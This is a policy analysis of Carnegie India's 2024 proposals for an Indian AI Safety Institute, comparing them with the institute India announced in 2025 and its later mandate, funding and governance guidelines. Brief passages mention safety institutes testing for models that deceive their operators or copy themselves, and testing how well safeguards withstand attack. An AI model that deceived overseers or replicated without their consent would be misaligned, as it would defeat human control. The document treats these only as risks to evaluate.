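# Carnegie India's proposals for an Indian AI Safety Institute

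## AI safety institutes and India's position in early 2024

In 2024 Amlan Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu, researchers at the New Delhi think tank Carnegie India, recommended that India consider setting up a national AI safety institute to give the state technical expertise it lacked. Their colleagues Tejas Bharadwaj and Rudra Chaudhuri wrote on the same question. Carnegie India takes no institutional positions, so the ideas are the researchers' own. On 30 January 2025 the Indian government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute.

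### What the first institutes did

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a state-backed body that tests AI models, researches their risks and advises government, usually without power to enforce rules. Governments, starting with the UK, began creating them at the end of 2023, when officials knew much less about the newest models than the companies building them did. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, that most of this work went on inside the big AI companies, and that nobody outside could check the results. Governments also hold secret knowledge that a tester may need to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon.

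The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It was to run evaluations, do basic safety research, and share its findings with policymakers, companies and other countries. The evaluations would cover misuse, such as help with cybercrime or with biological or chemical weapons, and effects on society, such as bias and manipulation. They would also test how well a model's safeguards withstand attempts to break them, and look for signs of loss of control, such as an ability to deceive human operators or to replicate without their help. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first job was to prepare tests for the powerful models due in 2024 and run them before those models were released.

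The UK institute could not stop a launch. The UK government said that the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. Part of the reason is technical. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but failing to find a dangerous ability proves much less, because the testers may have failed to elicit it. The institute can therefore provide information and, at best, an early warning. According to Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, it had tested five models by June 2024.

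Other governments followed within months, but they placed their institutes in different kinds of organizations. The United States housed its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body. NIST's standards are voluntary for private firms, so the institute's guidance was too. Singapore gave the role to the existing Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The European Union departed furthest from the British design. Its AI Office can request information from the companies that provide models, investigate breaches of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and impose sanctions. The office is also broader than an institute, and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes safety as the responsibility of one unit within it.

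People were already debating in 2024 whether an institute without powers is worth having. The Chennai legal scholar Sridhar (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World*, argued that voluntary standards amount to self-regulation, in which companies adopt and apply rules themselves, and do not lead to serious scrutiny. The British reply, in effect, was that the institute would supply evidence for other parts of the state to act on. This works only where such bodies exist. The UK had sector regulators, which it expected to apply a set of common AI principles. In India, Sridhar wrote, no regulator was then working on AI enforcement, so an advisory institute looked likely to be the only guiding body for a while.

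The UK institute is now called the AI Security Institute and still tests frontier models, some of them jointly with its American counterpart, according to NIST. The American institute is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for national security risks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's.

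### The Bletchley and Seoul summits

The idea of a national institute came out of the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Until then, according to Mohanty and Bharadwaj, companies had done little more than brief officials on the risks of their own models. At the summit, participating companies committed to independent testing of their latest models, which created a need for independent testers. Participating governments also agreed to a joint scientific report on advanced AI. The UK government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field, to chair the report, with the new institute as its secretariat.

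On the first day of the AI Safety Summit, the UK government (2023) announced that the EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, had agreed a common declaration. The *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) singles out "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The signatories worried about deliberate misuse and about models escaping human control, especially where cybersecurity and biotechnology were involved, and they resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks. They also allowed each country to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws, and spoke favourably of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

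The minister representing India took a firmer line in person, telling the summit that innovation should not get ahead of regulation (Mohanty and Sahu, *India's AI Strategy*, 2024).

Mohanty and Bharadwaj later cited India's signing of the Bletchley declaration as a sign of support for AI safety institutes. This is a generous reading, since the declaration never mentions institutes and its closest language is a line about developing "relevant public sector capability". Better evidence of India's support comes from the next summit.

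South Korea and the UK co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced several documents, and the difference between two of them matters for India. On the first day, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). India did not sign it. The signatories say that they may share information about models, track harms and safety incidents, and create evaluations and datasets together. They close with a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners".

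This founding text of the international network of AI safety institutes contains no budget, secretariat or rule for admitting new members. On the same day, the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* presented it as a commitment to launch the network, which is stronger than the wording the leaders had signed. The UK had put £100 million into its institute, while Australia and Italy signed although neither is among the countries that Mohanty and Bharadwaj or the Atlantic Council named as having one. The lack of an institute can therefore hardly explain India's absence on its own.

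In Seoul, sixteen AI companies also promised to take input from governments and safety institutes when deciding at what point a model's risks would become unmanageable. A country with an institute could hope to have some influence on those thresholds.

India does appear in the document from the second day, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU joined it. The list is much wider than the network's and includes Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, though not China. The ministers affirm the "unique role" of AI safety institutes in international cooperation. They plan to share good practice and evaluation datasets, work together on guidelines for safety testing, and aim for tests that work across borders. They also recognise a need for testing methods that take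 account of "cultural and linguistic diversity".

Mohanty and Sahu pointed out in February that structured data in Indian languages was scarce, and that the shortage had already led to bias and to models that represent Indians poorly. A model that passes safety tests in English may behave differently in Tamil or Marathi, and a foreign institute has little reason to test for this.

Mohanty and Bharadwaj took the ministerial statement as a sign of political appetite in India for a national institute. It is only weak evidence of that. Its paragraph on safety institutes refers throughout to institutes "and other relevant institutions", so a government could endorse it without planning to set up an institute. By the end of May 2024, India had agreed that such bodies were useful, but it did not have a safety institute and was not part of the group building the network.

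### India's ministry, its AI programme and the March 2024 advisory

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on technology regulation in India, was the ministry that would have to act. It said it preferred a "light touch". The fullest account of its approach is *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), which draws on anonymous interviews with seventeen officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. It describes a government that had been swinging between leaving AI alone and stepping in since 2022. In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. At around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that referred to regulating "high-risk AI systems", and the minister's remark at Bletchley followed.

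Mohanty and Sahu attribute the swings to disagreement inside the state. A member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had called in print for "proactive regulatory intervention", and one official working on AI policy complained to them that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks. The government had also asked the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, which advises the prime minister and cabinet on science, to consult the ministries and give strategic guidance on AI regulation. The central bank and the telecoms regulator had begun to set out the risks they saw in their sectors.

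The government was much clearer about spending. In March 2024 it launched the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme run by a division under MeitY, with an initial budget of 103 billion rupees (about $1.3 billion). Its seven pillars include computing power, foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses), datasets and skills. The seventh, Safe and Trusted AI, covers safety. The government expected AI to add nearly $500 billion to the economy by 2025. Mohanty and Sahu found that the prevailing view in industry was that strict regulation would prevent the mission from meeting its goals.

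In the same month the government issued an advisory that seemed to take a very different approach. It told companies to get the government's permission before deploying certain AI models in India, and to take steps against algorithmic discrimination and the spread of deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, audio or video of real people. Companies had to comply immediately. The advisory "jolted the industry", in Mohanty and Sahu's words. After sharp criticism, the government withdrew it and issued a new one, which was still in force that November.

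In their February essay, Mohanty and Sahu complained that India was fighting deepfakes with ad hoc advisories and legal threats while the problem persisted. They wanted the government to issue technical guidance on the responsible AI principles it had published in 2021, so that companies would know in advance what it expected of them. Only weeks later, in March, the government issued another advisory, this time with a permission requirement.

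The advisory gave companies reason to be nervous about any new AI body. India had no AI law, yet a requirement close to licensing had suddenly appeared, and Sridhar notes that the advisory raised many questions about its scope and legality. It was also unclear who had wanted it. One official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that the advisory resulted from another agency's influence and had not been MeitY's idea. That is a single anonymous source, and people close to MeitY had good reason to disown the advisory by then. But if the official was right, MeitY's assurances about a light touch did not bind the rest of government. A company could reasonably ask whether an institute that began by giving advice would end up handling permissions if another part of government wanted them.

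None of the industry representatives interviewed supported a standalone AI law. Some executives spoke of the "psychological costs" of new rules and cited the Apprentices Act of 1961 because it gives officials wide discretion to impose fines. One executive thought the government did not trust big technology companies enough for self-regulation to work.

However, the link between the advisory and a distrust of new institutions is an inference. Mohanty and Sahu do not report anyone in industry objecting to a safety institute on these grounds. Mohanty and Bharadwaj, writing three months after the advisory, expected the private sector to back one. They reasoned that a state able to test models itself would have less need of burdensome rules, and that shared testing methods would make it easier to sell the same product in several countries. They name no company that had told them this, so it is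 best read as a forecast. Companies could have distrusted new institutions and still supported a safety institute if they feared an office with the power to refuse permission, since a body that could only test and advise would have been much easier for them to accept.

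## What the Carnegie India authors proposed in 2024

Carnegie India's researchers published three texts on a national AI safety institute in 2024, with differing recommendations. In June, Mohanty and Bharadwaj briefly argued for creating one. In September, Rudra Chaudhuri, then the think tank's director, questioned whether India should copy the foreign model at all. In November, Mohanty and Sahu included an institute in a wider plan for governing AI.

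### June: the first case for an institute

Safety was already a pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, and work on Indian safety tools and frameworks had begun. Mohanty and Bharadwaj thought an institute could supply expertise and institutional backing for that work. They expected it to help companies too, through lighter regulation and easier access to foreign markets. They also thought it would keep India in the international talks on AI safety, including the next summit, in France.

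The diplomatic argument is weak as stated, because India had attended both earlier summits and joined a statement at each without having an institute. The argument is stronger when applied to the technical work between summits. Mohanty and Bharadwaj wrote that the international network would succeed only if its members' frameworks were interoperable despite differences in structure and powers. A country with no testing body has few people to send to work on making frameworks interoperable.

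The claim that testing capacity could "help counteract burdensome regulation" may also be too hopeful. A competent tester might reassure ministers that a new rule is unnecessary, but it might equally find faults that persuade them to introduce one.

Mohanty and Bharadwaj recommended that the government bring the interested parties together for a "strategic dialogue" on whether India needed an institute. They did not suggest a structure for one.

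### September: two camps and a different design

In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, Chaudhuri (2024) offered what he called "loose thoughts", drawn from conversations with people in industry, government and civil society. He found that opinion in India was split into two camps.

The first camp wanted India to set up an institute on its own terms. It expected the international network to shape global approaches to AI safety, whether through formal standards or through norms that governments would feel they had to consider. In its view, if only rich countries had institutes, they would write those norms. An Indian institute could act as a bridge between the Global North and South, and might encourage other developing countries to set up their own. This camp also wanted India to have the technical skill to test AI systems, which it thought the government might lack.

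Chaudhuri gives some idea of the views India would represent as a bridge between North and South. India had recently chaired the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an alliance of 29 countries, whose ministers agreed a declaration in December 2023 that stressed fair access to the resources needed to build AI. People in those negotiations held that access to computing power mattered at least as much as safety, which they saw as the main concern of the UK and the US. This makes the bridge argument harder to apply to a safety institute. The network's members had agreed to share testing methods and findings, so it is an odd place to negotiate over chips. Chaudhuri himself warns that the terms "North" and "South" hide competing national priorities. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had joined the Seoul ministerial statement in their own right, so it is not obvious that they needed India to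 represent their views.

The second camp, made up of industry representatives and policymakers, was unsure that an institute would do any good. They asked whether it would become "yet another bureaucracy for regulation", what it would add when several ministries already had their own views on regulating AI, and whether India was considering it only because the West wanted it to.

Chaudhuri writes that much of this scepticism came from seeing the foreign institutes as essentially rule-making bodies. The British institute cannot make rules, but the worry about India had some basis, since the March 2024 advisory had shown how quickly a permission requirement could appear. Chaudhuri's account casts doubt on Mohanty and Bharadwaj's forecast, made less than three months earlier, that the private sector would probably support an institute. He does not say how many people he spoke to or which camp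 was larger, so his account shows only that industry support was not assured.

Chaudhuri himself proposed dropping the model. He pointed to India's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for things like identity and payments that government and companies build services on. India had built privacy protections into the technology itself, which Chaudhuri calls a "third way" distinct from the American and European approaches. He thought India could be as inventive with AI safety, and that the result need not be called an institute.

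The institute would have a physical centre, at a leading technology university or an incubator for projects with a social purpose, and links to existing groups working on AI. The centre would have laboratories for people working on agriculture, water or health. Technologists from Kenya and Nauru would work there beside colleagues from Germany and the United States. They would get cheap computing and adapt open-source language models using data from India and countries with similar conditions. The ministries and committees already responsible for regulation would keep that role. Chaudhuri says the government had already done something similar in health and biotechnology.

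This meets the second camp's main objection, because a university laboratory is unlikely to become a licensing office. Chaudhuri wants the centre to meet the safety needs set out in the Bletchley Declaration, but the people he describes are building applications. None of them is testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack or advising a minister. The centre would probably learn useful things about how models fail in a clinic or on a farm, but the government would still have about as little expertise on the most capable models as it does now.

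The offer of cheap computing is also hard to reconcile with how two of Chaudhuri's colleagues would allocate India's AI chips. Mohanty and Sahu wrote two chapters for *A Tech Policy Planning Guide for India*, a collection that Bhandari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published on 13 November. One chapter is about the 45.6 billion rupees (about $544 million) that the IndiaAI Mission had set aside for computing, enough for at least 10,000 of the specialised chips that AI models run on. It was still unclear who would get to use the chips. Mohanty and Sahu proposed that before allocating any, the government should establish that India would lose a strategic or competitive advantage if it refused access. A Kenyan team working on irrigation, for example, would struggle to pass that test. Chaudhuri suggests that the centre could provide computing for a fraction of the mission's outlay, but he gives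 no figure and does not say who would pay.

### November: expertise kept apart from enforcement

In their other chapter in the collection, which does not mention a safety institute, Mohanty and Sahu argued that India should wait to regulate AI because nobody had yet assessed the risks in Indian conditions, worked out what existing law already covered, or studied the market well enough to know where it was failing. Not everyone at Carnegie India agreed. Ajay Kumar, a former defence secretary, argued in the same collection that a rule-based approach like the EU's suited India, and wanted a committee under a retired Supreme Court judge to draft a law.

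The argument for waiting depends on somebody collecting the missing evidence. Eight days later, Mohanty and Sahu published the long paper on AI regulation, which includes the institute among the bodies that would collect it. Besides the seventeen anonymous interviews, they had held public and closed-door discussions over several months. Anonymity presumably made the answers franker, but it also prevents readers from knowing how widely a given complaint was shared.

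"Multiple interviewees" doubted that the Indian government could carry out new AI regulations as things stood. Mohanty and Sahu sort the shortcomings in state capacity, meaning the expertise, money and powers a government needs to carry out its policies, into five:

- a lack of technical expertise
- a failure to issue clear and timely guidance
- a lack of investigative powers
- weak or inconsistent enforcement
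- a lack of ways for people to complain and get redress

Their remedy has two parts, which they call independent expertise and independent enforcement. The institute is part of independent expertise. It would directly address the lack of expertise and could help with guidance, since officials who understand a technology can explain their rules sooner and better. It could do very little about the other three problems, which need legal powers.

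The Carnegie India authors propose four functions for the institute: basic research, testing AI systems for safety, training people and raising awareness, and working with other countries on how to govern AI. They do not define these functions, but other parts of the paper suggest what each would involve.

Research would fill the clearest gap. Mohanty and Sahu found no credible classification of AI risks for India based on evidence of harm. A 2021 report from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, referred to risks without specifying them. The telecoms regulator listed a few before moving straight to principles, and a draft framework from the Telecom Engineering Centre dealt only with fairness. Mohanty and Sahu also wanted companies to make voluntary commitments on the safety and testing of their systems, but a government without its own testers has to take the results on trust.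 Training is the vaguest of the four, though it would most likely be for officials, given the first item on the list of weaknesses.

On collaboration, Mohanty and Sahu say that foreign institutes exchange information with "like-minded countries" and that India's would coordinate with the international network. They say little about the Global South, which Chaudhuri's text covers much more fully. In their February essay, Mohanty and Sahu had predicted that India's light-touch approach would appeal to developing countries, which did not want the rich world's "obsession" with existential risk to hold them back. They were presenting Indian policy as an example to others and did not propose any work for an institute to do for those countries.

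Mohanty and Sahu do not argue at length for separating expertise from enforcement, but there are good reasons to do so. A company will be more willing to show a faulty model to people who cannot fine it, and researchers can say more freely that a rule is not working if they are not responsible for it. The separation also addresses the fear, reported by Chaudhuri, that an institute would turn into a regulator.

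Mohanty and Sahu offer two routes to better enforcement. The government could give MeitY more resources to act as both policymaker and de facto regulator, or it could create a new regulator to enforce the Information Technology Act of 2000, India's main law on digital services, and to oversee AI governance. Only the second fits the heading of "independent enforcement". They blame poor enforcement partly on the lack of separation between government and regulator, and say their measures would help to separate policymaking from enforcement, but a larger MeitY would still do both. The first route might still be more practical, since strengthening a ministry is usually quicker than creating a regulator. They do not say which they prefer.

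### The institute's work in the November roadmap

Mohanty and Sahu close with a seven-step plan for AI policy, and the institute has a part in three of the steps.

It would help to assess risks. An inter-ministerial committee, or alternatively a parliamentary one, would coordinate this work, so the institute would contribute without being in charge. Mohanty and Sahu start from a table of thirteen risks and pick out five categories as the most relevant to regulation:

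- malicious uses, such as making and spreading harmful AI-generated content
- algorithmic discrimination, which may come from data that represent some groups badly
- transparency failures, where people cannot find out how a system is making decisions or what data went into it
- systemic risks, where finance, healthcare or national security depends on a handful of AI systems
- loss of control, where autonomous systems run without enough human oversight

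Mohanty and Sahu illustrate "loss of control" with a news story about an algorithm used by Spanish police, which classified a woman as safe before her husband killed her. In that case people relied too heavily on a fairly ordinary system. The British institute uses the term differently, and looks for signs that a model can deceive its operators or copy itself. Mohanty and Sahu include superintelligence among their thirteen risks but see no pressing need to regulate for it. An institute that followed this list would spend much of its time on systems already in use in banks, hospitals and police stations, and less on the unreleased models that were the British institute's first concern. Those priorities were defensible for India in 2024. They look less complete now that the most capable models can find and exploit software flaws, although the longer list did include cyberattacks on critical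 infrastructure.

The institute would next support an analysis of gaps in the law, alongside universities, law firms and think tanks. The analysis would sort problems into those that need no new regulation, those that need a clarification or a small amendment, and those that need new rules. Mohanty and Sahu put job losses in the first group and deepfakes in the second. For the third, one interviewee described a hospital that collects health data for a diagnosis and then uses it to train an AI model without the patient's knowledge. Consent law does not handle this well, because the patient did agree to the data being collected. A lawyer can say what the patient consented to, but may need the institute's technical help to establish what the model retains.

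The institute's remaining role would be to give the government independent advice and handle relations with the international network. Sector regulators such as the central bank would lead on rules in their own fields, MeitY would set a baseline for everyone, and the Prime Minister's Office or the National Security Council Secretariat would coordinate.

The institute has no stated role in the step on self-regulation, even though that is the policy Mohanty and Sahu want first, for at least six to twelve months. They argue that binding rules would be costly, citing the European Commission's estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost between €1.6 billion and €3.3 billion. Under co-regulation, government develops or endorses standards along with industry, but they consider this approach broken in India, where the government had rejected several such proposals from the online gaming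 industry. Self-regulation is cheaper to run and lets officials learn from companies.

Mohanty filled the gap in a 2025 paper, which proposed that the institute set benchmarks, compare companies' transparency reports, and advise companies on following voluntary guidelines. He wanted it to concentrate at first on research, testing and standardisation, and to stay out of rulemaking and enforcement. Having someone outside the industry compare the reports would make empty promises easier to spot. This would answer a complaint he and Sahu had heard, that self-regulation does little to separate good actors from bad ones. Mohanty discloses in the paper that he consults for organisations that could benefit from its findings, and he used to lead public policy for Google in India. Both facts are relevant to his argument for letting companies regulate themselves, though neither makes it wrong.

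The timetable is also a problem. The government had only begun consulting on an institute when the November paper came out, and six to twelve months is hardly enough for a new body to hire people, find partners, agree on methods and then produce much. The first decision about whether self-regulation was working would therefore probably have to rely on other evidence, such as the competition authority's market study.

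### Independence and access to models

Mohanty and Sahu report that experts wanted the government to think carefully about the institute's scope and structure, but they do not propose a structure themselves. They do not specify a budget, a staff size, or whether the institute should have its own statute or sit inside a ministry. They also do not explain how it would compete with AI companies for staff or get access to models to test. These omissions are understandable in a recommendation that takes up a few sentences of a long paper, but "independent expertise" depends on these details.

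The institute's independence depends first on whom it is meant to be independent of. It could be independent of industry and still be part of government. The British AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the institute's researchers as working away from the conflicts of interest they would face in companies.

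Independence from the ministry is harder to secure because MeitY writes technology policy and also runs the programme that pays for Indian AI models. An institute under it might have to report that a model its own ministry had funded was unsafe. One activist told Mohanty and Sahu that government use of AI needed immediate intervention because it was more likely to affect people's legal rights, and called for a review of facial recognition in public services. A unit whose director answers to the ministry could investigate such a system but might find it difficult to publish the result.

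In their November paper, Mohanty and Sahu attribute the failure of co-regulation in India to an unwillingness to cede authority, poor governance structures, a lack of financial independence and conflicts of interest. Nothing suggests that a safety institute would avoid these problems. A ministry could house one and still protect its independence, for example by fixing its budget for several years and giving it the right to publish without approval. Chaudhuri's university hub would start out more independent of government, although it too would need outside funding.

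Access to models is the other difficulty. The British institute has no legal right to it, but in 2023 OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed voluntary agreements to give it early access, according to Security Today's *Indian Govt to launch National AI Safety Institute soon*. A body with no powers can therefore test unreleased models if companies choose to cooperate. It is less certain that they would do the same for India. India can offer a very large market, but a new institute would have no record of keeping secrets or of finding anything the companies had missed. The question was still relevant in April 2026, when Kaur (2026), in *India Flags AI Safety Concerns in Talks With Anthropic Over ‘Mythos’ System*, reported that the Indian government was discussing its concerns about Mythos with Anthropic, the model's American developer.

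Without any agreement, an institute could still download open models and test commercial ones through the same interfaces that customers use. It could then find out whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Marathi than in English, or whether a hiring tool marks down applicants from certain groups. But this access would not let it examine a model before release or see how it behaves with its safeguards removed.

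Mohanty and Sahu want the government to impose new duties only where there is evidence of market failure, and would give it the power to require testing and audits on that condition. But companies hold some of that evidence, and a company with a bad test result has little reason to volunteer it. An institute that relies on voluntary cooperation may therefore find the least where the problems are worst, and the lack of findings could be mistaken for a reason not to regulate.

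Public purchasing offers a partial solution. One executive told Mohanty and Sahu that companies would follow voluntary rules to win valuable procurement contracts, and Mohanty later suggested making adherence to such rules a condition of public contracts and of IndiaAI Mission funding. The government could also make access for the institute's testers a condition, without passing a law. This would give it leverage over companies that want to sell to the Indian state or receive its funding, but much less over a foreign developer whose model Indians only use online.

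## The institute India announced in 2025, compared with the proposals

### The October 2024 consultation

MeitY was already consulting on a safety institute when Mohanty and Sahu published their long paper. Its questions appear in the Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute's Stakeholder Consultation* (2024). The ministry asked what the institute's objectives and structure should be, how it could develop safety tools suited to India, who its partners should be, and what role it should play in global discussions on standards. The questions the foundation answered did not cover the institute's powers. They also did not cover whether India needed an institute, the question Mohanty and Bharadwaj had wanted to start with in June.

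The foundation, a Delhi non-profit that works on access to information in marginalised communities, nevertheless proposed that every AI innovation should have its own safety committee, with an outside member from a database kept by the institute, and that nobody should deploy a tool without the committee's clearance. This resembles the permission requirement of March 2024, except that a committee would give the permission. The foundation also wanted civil society groups to hold at least a fifth of the seats on the institute's governing body, and the institute to work on ways for people to complain about biased or faulty systems. Mohanty and Sahu were also concerned about weak redress, but they treated it mainly as an enforcement problem.

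In *India's AI Safety Institute*, Sahiba (2024) wrote more about structure than Mohanty and Sahu did. Sahiba, who managed AI work at The Dialogue, another Delhi think tank, favoured a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central body would assign work to partners including startups, large companies, universities, civil society groups and government bodies. The institute would set standards, test for safety and advise policymakers, and would concentrate on how hospitals, lenders and other users apply AI.

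Ikigai Law's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025) summarises a roundtable that the law firm held with more than twenty people from industry, government, embassies, universities and civil society. They agreed that the institute should not have regulatory powers, and several liked a hub and spoke structure. The roundtable put more weight on advising others on test design, whereas Mohanty and Sahu made testing one of the institute's own functions. Ikigai Law advises technology companies, which may have influenced who came and what the summary emphasised, but the consensus it reports on powers is consistent with what Mohanty and Sahu wanted.

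On 20 December 2024 Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house, asked the government whether it envisaged the institute as an adviser and not a regulator. The written reply, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), covers India's place in AI rankings and the progress of the IndiaAI Mission at length, but does not answer his question. A plain answer would have done a lot to ease the fear, which Chaudhuri had reported in September, that the institute would become another regulatory bureaucracy.

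### The announcement and the funded projects

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, announced the institute on 30 January 2025, together with subsidised access to more than 18,000 AI chips and a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models. According to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), the IndiaAI Mission would incubate the institute under its Safe and Trusted AI pillar. Universities, research bodies and companies would join the institute's hub and take up projects. The research would use Indian datasets and account for India's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. The ministry did not name a director or give a budget, staff size or opening date.

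It also listed eight projects that the pillar was funding:

- Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur: machine unlearning, which makes a trained model forget chosen material without damaging the rest of what it can do
- IIT Roorkee: synthetic data and training methods that reduce bias
- National Institute of Technology Raipur: reducing bias in medical image analysis and diagnosis
- DIAT Pune and the company Mindgraph Technology: explainable AI that analyses human activity in crowded places, for security
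- IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and the Telecom Engineering Centre: privacy-preserving machine learning that holds up under attack
- IIIT Delhi and the Telecom Engineering Centre: a three-step process for certifying that an AI system is fair
- Civic Data Labs: ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for involving citizens in audits of algorithms
- Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and the Telecom Engineering Centre: Track-LLM, which looks for gaps in the frameworks for testing large language models

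The ministry selected all eight of these projects before it announced the institute, so they reflect the pillar's priorities more than the institute's. Most are about bias, privacy or transparency. The crowd project is an odd use of a safety budget because it would produce a tool for watching people, although a human could interpret the tool's results.

The government had opened a second funding round on 10 December 2024. A committee selected five of the more than 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI selects 5 projects to advance safe and trusted AI in country* describes the projects. Three are about detecting deepfakes or forgeries, including a tool called AI Vishleshak that IIT Mandi is developing with Himachal Pradesh's forensic service. Another examines gender bias in language models for agriculture. The last will produce penetration-testing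 tools, which attack a model to find its weak points. Of the five, it comes closest to the British institute's work on safeguards.

*Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, a March 2026 report by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives MeitY's five-year budget for the mission. The Safe and Trusted AI pillar gets 204.6 million rupees (about $2.4 million), or 0.2% of the total. Overheads and contingencies get five times as much. The whole pillar has about a quarter as much money for five years as the American centre has for one. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Indian salaries are lower and partner universities already have laboratories, but the budget would not pay for much testing of the largest models.

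### The call for partners

On 9 May 2025 IndiaAI, the division that runs the mission, invited organisations to become partners of the institute and published its four-part mandate. The institute is to develop Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems for reducing AI risks, and to produce frameworks, guidelines and other support for AI governance that suit India. It is also to lead training and awareness programmes and strengthen the country's "preparedness for next-generation AI systems".

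Each partner must create an AISI Cell to carry out the work the institute assigns to it. Applicants name the areas in which they could help, and the institute divides the work based on factors including those offers and the partners' expertise. It can change a partner's assignment as needs change. Universities, research institutes, startups, companies, trusts and government agencies could apply if they had technical expertise in AI and the necessary infrastructure. Each organisation could submit only one proposal, though IndiaAI encouraged joint proposals.

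IndiaAI extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July 2025. It does not appear to have published a list of its chosen partners, so outsiders cannot tell how many Cells exist, if any. A project grant does not make a university a partner, though the universities with funded projects are obvious candidates. A year after the deadline, a minister told Parliament that the institute was still "being established", according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026).

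Mohanty and Sahu left open how a public body can compete with AI companies for staff. The Cells are a sensible response, because a professor can work for one without giving up a university post. But the expertise stays in the partner institutions. If the aim is to build state capacity, the hub needs enough skilled people of its own to choose the right tests, judge the results and explain them to ministers.

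### What the November 2025 Guidelines added

In July 2025 MeitY appointed a committee, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, to draft a national framework for AI governance. Mohanty, by then a non-resident fellow of NITI Aayog, was a member. On 5 November the ministry published the committee's non-binding *India AI Governance Guidelines*.

The committee recommended an AI Governance Group to set policy and coordinate it across government. The group would be a small permanent body of ministries and regulators under the Principal Scientific Adviser. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee, appointed by MeitY, would brief it on new capabilities, risks, gaps in regulation and developments abroad. The safety institute would test and evaluate AI systems, draft standards, train people and represent India in the international network of AI safety institutes. It would also give both bodies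 risk assessments and updates on industry compliance. Sector regulators would continue to enforce the rules in their own fields.

The expert committee and the institute would both study emerging risks and gaps in regulation. It would make sense for the institute to produce the evidence and the committee to advise on what to do about it, but the drafters do not specify this division of work.

They also said that bodies such as the institute should issue guidance notes, model codes or circulars explaining how existing laws apply to AI, a job that the call for partners does not spell out. This would address one of the five weaknesses listed in Mohanty and Sahu's paper, the failure to issue clear and timely guidance. But this is legal work, and a network of engineering departments is not an obvious choice for it. A company would also still want to know whether the regulator agreed with the institute's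 reading of the law.

The wording of the Guidelines is close to that of the 2024 paper in places. The committee lists the paper's five categories of risk, from malicious uses to loss of control, in the same order and under almost the same names, and adds national security. Both texts call for a risk framework based on evidence of harm, a review of gaps in the law, targeted amendments and a "whole of government" approach.

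Mohanty may have brought the paper's ideas into the committee, but the committee does not say who wrote which passage, and many of the ideas were already in circulation. Mohanty and Sahu cite a report commissioned by the UK government that uses "malicious use" and "systemic risks" as categories, and they found senior Indian officials already in favour of a risk-based approach. The committee could also draw on an earlier government draft and more than 2,500 public submissions.

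The committee also departed from the paper by giving the coordination of AI policy to the new group, not to the Prime Minister's Office or the National Security Council Secretariat. It relied on existing regulators, where Mohanty and Sahu had suggested a new one as an option. It also described what the institute would provide as "technical expertise", where they had called it "independent expertise".

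### The proposal and the institute, item by item

| | 2024 proposal | Mandate of May 2025 | Guidelines of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Foundational research | Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems | Risk analysis, forecasting and draft standards |
| Testing | One of the four functions | Tools for testing, but no stated duty to test | Tests and evaluates AI systems |
| Training | Training and awareness | Training and awareness | Training in AI safety |
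| International work | Cross-border collaboration and links with the network | Absent | Represents India in the network |
| Next-generation systems | Absent from the four functions | Preparedness | Forecasting research |
| Independence | "Independent expertise", with no structure | A hub inside MeitY's programme, with outside partners | A dedicated secretariat, with no separate legal status |
| Enforcement | Separate from the institute | Absent | Left to sector regulators |

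The May mandate matches the proposals most closely on training. It falls short on testing, because benchmarks are of little use until someone runs models against them and reports the scores. The benchmarks may also still be missing. In October 2026, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed to a lack of Indian benchmarks, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

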